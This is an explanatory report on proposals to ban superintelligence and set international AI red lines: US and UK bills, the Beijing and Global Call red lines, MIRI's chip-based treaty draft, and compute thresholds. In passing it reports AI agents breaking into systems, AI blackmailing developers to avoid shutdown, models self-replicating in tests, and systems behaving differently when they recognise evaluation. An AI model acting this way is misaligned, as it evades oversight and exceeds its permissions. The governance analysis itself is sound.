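When FLI launched the 2025 statement, it quoted a poll of 2,000 American adults. According to Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe or never developed, while 5% favored the status quo.

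The March 2026 poll used wording closer to the text of the demand. The pollsters surveyed 1,004 likely US voters through web panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. In the results published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% agreed and 9% disagreed that superintelligence should be prohibited until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably. Support was higher for off-switches (83%) and for the ban on designs that copy or improve themselves (76%).

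Another question offered a choice between keeping humans in charge, "with strong oversight and limits", and fast, lightly regulated AI. Eighty per cent chose the first and 10% the second. Neither option suited someone who wanted moderate rules and rapid progress.

The 69% figure deserves more weight, but it probably overstates support for an actual law. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one included reassurances about science and public consent but did not mention China, delayed medicines or prison sentences. Advocates of the ban paid for the survey, which covered only the United States. Even so, wording alone cannot easily explain a seven-to-one margin. The result is also fair evidence that "strong public buy-in" for building superintelligence does not currently exist in the United States.

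### From the statement to bills

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, quoted nearly the whole statement in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on 25 March. The bill's findings attribute the demand to Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders", and also quote the 2023 pause letter at length. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on federal review of AI products, job losses, electricity prices and the environment, but it would not prohibit superintelligence.

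On 3 September, Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence with Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to do so. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on advanced models until the department was staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Companies also could not fine-tune those models during the pause.

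Under Sanders and Casar's bill, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* calls the "corporate death penalty". Some employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

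Sanders quoted the FLI statement in March and spoke at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly on 15 September, so the statement probably influenced the bill. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents probably did too, because the sponsors' press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, begins its argument with AI models that hack into computers. However, the sponsors dropped both of FLI's conditions, so their ban is permanent regardless of any scientific agreement.

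In January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government to champion an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 8 September, Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold international meetings on the subject twice a year. It too has no conditions for lifting the ban.

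More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), though ministers were "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A bill from an individual MP rarely becomes law without government support, and Mondaq expected this one to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Sobel presents it as a way to make the government reckon with the threat.

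The American bill has more potential support now that the Democrats have won both houses of Congress in November's election. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, one of the House sponsors, urged her party to put the ban and the pause at the top of its agenda. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* puts the new Democratic majorities at about 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Ending a filibuster takes 60 senators, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Trump told the UN in September that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", though he was using the word to mean AI in general.

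### Can a law define superintelligence?

A company needs to know whether a project is legal before starting it. It cannot learn this from FLI's description of superintelligence, because nobody can check whether a system outperforms all humans at nearly everything until the system exists, and by then the prohibition has failed. The two bills use other definitions.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | What would end the ban |
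|---|---|---|
| FLI statement, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Nothing before scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| US bill as announced, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Nothing |
| US bill as introduced, 23 September 2026 | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Nothing |
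| British bill, September 2026 | AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | Nothing |

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The first version arguably covered models already on sale, which match people at a broad range of tasks. The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, requires a system to exceed human performance across "most domains", but doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert.

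The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, people could not own or fund such systems either. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. The press release supports this objection, since it says models have already shown they can hack, create new viruses and automate AI research.

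The sponsors would reply that this is the purpose, since they want to halt dangerous capabilities immediately. Casar points out that the bill would not pause all AI. Their position is coherent, but it goes well beyond the FLI statement, and people who signed that statement have not necessarily endorsed the bill.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* does not define superintelligence by comparison with human intelligence, so a fairly simple program that could disable police and military networks might count. The draft also regulates three kinds of precursor. Suppliers of computing power would have to record their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain AI skills, including cyberattack and the manipulation of people. Automated AI research would be a crime if the AI had "material autonomy", meaning that it shaped the goals or methods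 of the research without a person's approval before each major stage. This settles the question the Pro-Human declaration left open. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

A law can define superintelligence well enough to enforce a ban, but only by also restricting AI development that falls short of it. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how close one thinks the danger is. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years will want a wide safety margin, while those who think it is fifty years away will see the law as a ban on useful research.

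### Would a ban hand the lead to rivals?

Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and critics of FLI in Silicon Valley and the White House say its campaigns would give China an advantage. If only law-abiding countries stopped, someone else would build superintelligence first.

In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues that no one would win by building superintelligence, because no country could control it and it would threaten its makers as much as their enemies. He therefore wants an American ban to come with agreements with other countries and efforts to deter those that refuse. He also opposes pacing, because slower development would still lead to an uncontrollable system.

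The incentive to race depends largely on whether the country that built superintelligence could control it. If it could not, China and the United States have the same reason to stop, and racing makes no sense for either. If control is possible but difficult, the first country to achieve it might gain an enormous advantage, and each would suspect the other of trying. Miotti's argument also has to persuade governments that do not share his premise. Until they accept it, a ban in one country removes only some of the competitors.

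Sanders and Casar would act in the United States first and use export controls and diplomacy to get other countries to follow. The British draft bill applies only where a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. It could cover research at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but not work that OpenAI does wholly in California. Casar told reporters that some in the industry oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Hassabis and Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did the same, and Sanders quoted them in his March bill.

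### Does the warning feed hype?

AI companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, and a letter from Nobel laureates about machines that could outthink humanity may help them attract investors. The preamble to the FLI statement repeats the companies' target of building superintelligence in the coming decade but does not address whether they can meet it.

But the statement would forbid the product that the hype is meant to sell, and the chiefs of the leading AI companies did not sign it at launch. The objection is also about the effects of the warning, not whether it is true. In November 2025 the British minister Lloyd (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence but told Parliament that the possibility must be taken seriously. If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, FLI's prohibition would forbid nothing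 that anyone could build, but the bills' rules on precursors would still impose burdens.

### What would people give up?

Superintelligence might cure diseases and end poverty, and a prohibition would delay or prevent those benefits. Supporters of the ban reply that narrower tools can deliver most of them. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the statement, wants "specific AI tools" for medicine and national security, and Casar speaks of medical breakthroughs from AI, which his bill would not affect.

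This reply depends on useful tools being separate products from superintelligence. Some tools are separate, such as programs that predict protein shapes. But companies also expect general-purpose models to do scientific research, and the same improvements could make those models better at hacking or designing their successors. A strict rule on precursors would therefore prevent some of the medical progress that its supporters hope to keep.

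A better argument for the ban is that people can still get the benefits of superintelligence after a delay, but nobody can reverse extinction. A patient who dies during the delay never gets those benefits, so the case depends on how likely catastrophe is and how long the ban lasts. The argument is also much stronger for FLI's version than for the bills, because FLI's conditional prohibition postpones the benefits until scientists and the public are satisfied, while the bills' permanent one gives them up unless a later legislature repeals it.

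## What are the proposed international red lines, and has any been agreed?

A red line forbids one use or behaviour of AI and leaves the rest legal, so it is a smaller commitment for governments than a ban on superintelligence. The largest campaign for such limits, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gave governments until the end of 2026 to agree on them. By early December they had not agreed on any AI red line with international enforcement. A few non-binding texts come close, but those on nuclear weapons and mass surveillance predate the campaign.

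### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the call on 22 September 2025 at a high-level UN meeting. Three organisations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

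Several senior people at AI companies signed in their own names, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Their employers did not sign, but Z.ai, a Chinese developer of large language models, signed as an organisation.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for an international agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026, but does not specify which red lines it should contain. The organisers offer examples without endorsing any of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign, because someone worried about child abuse images and someone worried about losing control of AI did not have to agree on priorities. It also lets a government declare its support for red lines without accepting any specific restriction.

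### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

The organisers sort their examples into uses and behaviours, but impersonation can be either. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a rule for each. The rule on use would bar anyone from directing a system to impersonate someone, and the rule on behaviour would require developers to build systems that never claim to be human, even if a user tells them to.

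A ban on a use of AI applies to the people who operate the system, and a court can enforce it after the offence, as with forgery. A ban on an AI system's behaviour is in practice a duty on its developers, because nobody can prosecute software. The OECD article would require developers to prove before release that a system will stay within the red line, since a fine would not remedy the harm once people had lost control of the system.

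| Campaign's example | Type | Closest existing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI control of nuclear launches | Use | A 2024 understanding between the American and Chinese presidents, not binding |
| Mass surveillance and social scoring | Use | A 2021 UNESCO recommendation, not binding |
| Posing as a human without saying so | Use | None worldwide, though EU law requires disclosure |
| Killing without meaningful human control | Use | None on autonomous weapons |
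| Manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion | Use | None |
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Binding weapons treaties, none of them written for AI |
| Copying or improving itself without human authorisation | Behaviour | None |
| Continuing to run when people try to stop it | Behaviour | Shutdown commitments in the Paris Call of November 2026, not binding |

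Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed no treaty. Their understanding is narrower than the campaign's example of a red line, which would also keep AI out of other critical command decisions. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party to the understanding.

All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted the recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. They included China, which runs one of the world's largest networks of surveillance cameras, but not the United States, which was not a member at the time.

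The conventions on biological and chemical weapons bind states. A government that designed a nerve agent for war would break the Chemical Weapons Convention whether or not it used AI. But neither convention sets a standard for AI models that could help a private individual design such a weapon.

National rules also focus on uses. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They found that prohibitions target how a system is used nearly four times as often as what it can do. They argue that enforcement therefore has to wait until harm occurs.

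### The Beijing statement

Eighteen months before the Global Call, a group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed a list of red lines that covered only AI behaviours. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risk. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 experts signed the resulting statement. They included Bengio, Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

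In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed that no AI system should:

- have the ability to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
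- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the rest, because a test is worthless if the system can fake the result.

The scientists left out surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are politically sensitive, and this probably made it easier for people close to the Chinese government to sign. They were also more specific about enforcement than the Global Call's signatories. They proposed that governments register the most powerful models, that international auditors check each country's rules, and that countries that fell short lose access to global markets. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* added that developers must show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines.

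According to the hosts' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm. No government has signed the list.

### A worked example: self-replication

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the software that runs it. A system that can access its own weights may be able to copy them to another computer and start a second copy of itself. If that computer belonged to someone else, the copy would keep running after the developer switched off the original.

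The OECD article considers self-replication easier to define than "power-seeking", because copying involves identifiable actions. A state could sign a clause like this one: *no company may build or release a system able to install a working copy of itself on a computer outside its operator's control, unless a named person has approved that copy.*

Both existing proposals are broader because they also cover self-improvement. They differ on what people must do. In the Global Call's example, human authorisation is enough, so a company could authorise its AI agents to build a more capable successor and then take no part in the work. The Beijing scientists also required human assistance, so people would have to take part. Their wording explicitly covers new systems of similar or greater ability.

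An examiner could test for a breach of a red line on self-replication by putting the system in a sealed network with its own weights and an empty server, and seeing whether a second working copy appears. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a test of the whole process, whereas earlier evaluations had covered separate subtasks. Of the 32 systems tested, 11 replicated themselves. *SOCK* (2025) presents another test of self-replication and publishes its task files and logs so that others can repeat the work. A government could therefore check a rival's results if it had access to the model.

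The Global Call's organisers suggest that an international body modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities could verify compliance. They also see a role for the existing network of government AI safety institutes, which have the expertise but mostly lack the authority. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had no power to act on its findings, so a tester that discovered a breach could be unable to stop the model's release.

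Some cases would remain hard to classify. The OECD article recommends agreeing first on what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the gap between them. It is clearly acceptable for a model to start a hundred copies on the company's servers when an engineer tells it to, and clearly unacceptable for a model to secretly send its weights to a server abroad. But suppose an agent has permission to buy computing power and, to meet a deadline, rents a server and starts more copies of itself. Nobody approved the copies. The company would also say that it controls the rented server, in which case the clause above would not apply.

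The result also depends on the test conditions. A model that fails when its weights are protected may succeed when they are unprotected, so a treaty would have to specify the set-up. Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem experts raised at a December 2025 workshop in London. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises their discussion.

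A red line on self-improvement is even harder to draw. The London participants pointed out that companies already use AI to improve AI, and that the process is continuous. There is no obvious point at which to forbid it, so any threshold would look arbitrary to the companies just above it.

### Too vague, or already crossed?

Many proposed red lines depend on words that two governments could read differently. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift", a common term for the help a model might give someone making a biological weapon. The term describes a real concern but has no numerical threshold that regulators could enforce consistently. Experiments can measure uplift by comparing how well people perform a task with and without AI. Governments would still have to decide how large a difference is too large, but they already set limits of this kind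 for radiation and air pollution.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers were split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger "a big response" when crossed, which is milder than a ban.

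Some systems also appear to have crossed the proposed lines already. The self-replication study concluded this in 2025, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 at least resembles the cyberattacks on the Beijing list. According to Schwab and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in the same month that agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people in nineteen events across ten test runs.

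A red line can still be useful after it has been crossed. The Global Call's organisers cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed while they still had stockpiles. Its members have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons since it took effect in 1997. The comparison works less well for AI models that anyone can download, because inspectors cannot find and delete every copy.

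The burden of proof is a more serious difficulty. The OECD article says that developers of current language models probably cannot show that their systems will stay within a red line. It argues that the standard should still depend on what people need for their protection, as with nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate very low failure rates before they switch a reactor on. This position is consistent, but a government that adopted it would have to keep many current models off the market until someone found a better way to build them. The organisers, by contrast, present red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree, and as compatible with continued innovation. Red lines that only required models to pass a set of tests would fit that description, but they would miss any danger that the tests did not reveal.

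### Türk's appeal to the Human Rights Council

Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, was the most prominent UN official to adopt the term in 2026. In a speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 7 September, published as *HRC63* (2026), he asked countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification and promised to write to the companies.

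Türk did not list any red lines. He came closest when he said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". CNA's *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* interpreted the remark about escaping as an allusion to the July break-in.

Türk cited the concerns of "industry insiders" but did not mention the Global Call. By then the phrase "red lines" was in wide use, and not always in the campaign's sense. For example, government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in China, asked Beijing to set its own red lines for AI because of concerns about job losses and data security (Ji, *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government 'red lines'*). Türk's speech came after the campaign and used its vocabulary, but there is no direct evidence that the campaign prompted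 it. In any case, his office cannot bind governments.

The 22 leaders who signed the Finnish-Norwegian statement two weeks later referred to "capability thresholds" but did not set any. In November, states extended their talks on autonomous weapons by two years without committing to binding limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

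### The end-of-2026 deadline

The call wanted enforcement in place by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' own timetable governments would only be starting to negotiate a treaty by then. The organisers hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would produce a fuller set, and that a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open treaty negotiations by the end of the year. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, a CIVICUS Lens interview, describes the same sequence.

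The organisers say they talked to diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months, including one in Delhi during the summit. They do not report that any state endorsed a red line there. They list leaders who have supported binding international limits, but some of that support predates the campaign, including that of Pope Francis, who died five months before it began.

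The experts at the London workshop had already broadly agreed that governments were likely to avoid binding international limits for now, and that writing red lines into public purchasing rules, financing agreements and industry-specific regulations made more sense than waiting for a treaty. The Future Society, which published this conclusion, is one of the campaign's organisers.

In July 2026 the campaign still gave the original deadline on its website and said that 2026 "must be the year the world acts". It listed three remaining opportunities: the Geneva meeting, the UN General Assembly in September and France's presidency of the G7, which runs until 31 December. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that there was still no agreement when Türk spoke, four months before the deadline. The General Assembly's September meetings did not produce one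 either.

In late November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wants countries to develop it within a year. That would mean late 2027, and such a framework could manage risks without prohibiting anything. Guterres leaves office on the last day of December, which is also the campaign's deadline.

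## How would an international agreement on advanced AI work?

Guterres asked governments only to start discussing a framework, but researchers have been drafting treaties on advanced AI since 2023. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on developing any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of computation. Later drafters have mostly kept this approach, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software or ideas. Drafters disagree about whether to forbid training above the limit or allow it under supervision.

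### A ban enforced through chips

The strictest detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary to show what FLI's prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would start the agreement and form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Other countries would join later. A technical body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits, and either founder could veto its decisions.

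The sponsors of the American and British bills struggled to define superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so they add a legal presumption that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
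| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

The last rule targets models whose weights are already public. Nobody can recall those files, but a treaty could stop companies from improving them much. The limits are low even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times what the draft allows.

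A company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations would first give the technical body an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would check that the company was using only training methods on an approved list, and both countries' inspectors would have to consent in writing before the run began. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also make exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

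These rules work only if nobody can train large models in secret. The draft therefore covers every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would then update the register every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision. Owners would keep ownership of their chips, but those with small clusters might have to house them in a larger data centre and use them remotely.

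The technical body would also track new chips, starting at the factory. This is practical because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. The Executive Council could cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

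The most controversial article restricts research. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments would control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, faster AI chips, and ways to spread training across many sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because better algorithms would let people reach dangerous capabilities without breaking the limits on computation.

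They also concede that the agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They argue that these drawbacks are worth accepting because racing to superintelligence poses even greater risks, including authoritarian rule, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might hold unrivalled power. This argument is persuasive only to someone who shares their estimate of the danger. A government that considered catastrophe very unlikely would not think it justified restricting an entire science for decades.

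### Licences and inspectors

ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, published its own plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2024. It aims to remove the risk of extinction for at least 20 years through a response coordinated by countries rather than imposed by a single power. The plan restricts AI that improves itself, AI that can escape its containment, and superintelligence. It is less restrictive than MIRI's draft on other advanced models, which developers could build under licence. They could release a system only after presenting a valid safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to use.

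Much of this work would fall to national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that treaty drafters cannot assume such independence in China, and uses Chinese regulation of technology, finance and energy to show how enforcement can fail. MIRI's draft depends less on honest national regulators, because each founding country would have its own inspectors in the other's data centres. Those inspections would also make the agreement harder to negotiate.

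Others want an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would set standards and inspect but not ban. Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested one in May 2023. Their agency would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the release of systems that didn't meet its standards. *New AI safety treaty paper out* presents a similar treaty, based on a review of proposals made since 2023. Companies could train models above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight, including audits of the models and of information security. The scientists' letter of October 2026 asked for something milder, a body for containment standards and incident reports.

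The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each country declares the material it holds, and inspectors count it, seal it and film it. Scher and colleagues report that the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If a country's declaration does not match what inspectors find, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

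The IAEA cannot enter a country without that country's agreement, shut down a reactor or punish anyone. Its safety standards for nuclear power are mostly advisory. It failed to notice Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, when inspectors were visiting only the sites Iraq had declared. Many countries have since agreed to give it wider access. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. An agency with this record might still be worth having for AI, but MIRI's researchers think a single failure would be fatal, and they compare the danger of one superintelligence to that of a thermonuclear war.

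The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails for technical reasons. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can weigh both. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Uranium fuel for an ordinary power station needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas the chips that run a chatbot can also help train its successor. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

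The politics would also differ, because the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons and has no power over the arsenals of those that have not. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which lead the field, and with private companies whose most valuable secrets are in the buildings it needs to inspect.

### What inspectors could see

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect both the buildings and their heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Sixteen H100s can draw about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home electric car charger might use.

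Governments would have to find the smaller clusters through sales records, reporting laws, interviews with technicians and, if necessary, the police. Each government would search its own territory, so an agreement also needs safeguards against a government that hides its own chips. The draft's safeguards are whistleblowers, foreign intelligence services and short-notice "challenge inspections".

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues from outside the building. Inspectors with access can get better evidence, because chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when running a finished one. Inspectors could also require slow cables between the chips, which would make large-scale training impractical but still allow a company to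 serve its customers. The operator could also declare every job, and inspectors could rerun some to check that the results match. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

Chips could eventually have built-in monitoring mechanisms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can resist tampering by a state that fears being caught. Until then, they see no alternative to gathering chips in places that inspectors can visit.

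Research is the hardest activity to verify, since a researcher can develop a better algorithm on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues think verification is somewhat easier because few people have the necessary skills, perhaps thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, and an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would suggest that somebody had done forbidden work. But once AI agents do much of the research, inspectors will also have to monitor what existing models are used for, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive controls than their draft contains.

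Even willing companies limit what inspectors may publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations. This was a voluntary arrangement between two American organisations. An inspector who reported to Beijing would meet more resistance at an American company, as would an American inspector at a Chinese one.

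### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Limiting computation is a substitute for limiting capability. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A computation limit becomes less effective over time because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given score fell about sixfold a year. The score is on a single scale that combines the results of many benchmarks, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests.

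Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that number falls sixfold each year. After *t* years it takes 10^26 / 6^*t*, which is about 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The table also shows the training time on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unregistered, and on 1,000 H100s, which intelligence services might not find. These times use the draft's own optimistic assumptions about how fast the chips run.

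| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 200 years | 3.2 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 33 years | 6 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 5.6 years | 32 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 11 months | 5 days |

A threshold of 10^26 would miss this capability almost immediately. MIRI's ban at 10^24 would cover it for about two and a half years. In the third year, someone could train the model in under a year on chips that nobody had to declare.

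The real decline could be slower. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Some of developers' gains also come from copying techniques from stronger models or training on those models' output, and these would shrink if the strongest models stopped improving. But progress comes in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

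The technical body could lower the threshold as algorithms improved, but to keep pace with a sixfold annual gain, it would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^22 within two years, and a year later to a level that 16 H100s reach in less than four days. The ban would then apply to ordinary university laboratories. Without the research restrictions, no threshold would hold for long, so they are essential to MIRI's design.

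Anthropic has since shown that some thresholds were already too high. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many had taken far fewer. Outsiders had generally guessed higher figures. A rule based only on 10^26, the threshold in California's law and formerly in Biden's executive order, would therefore miss most of a leading company's new models.

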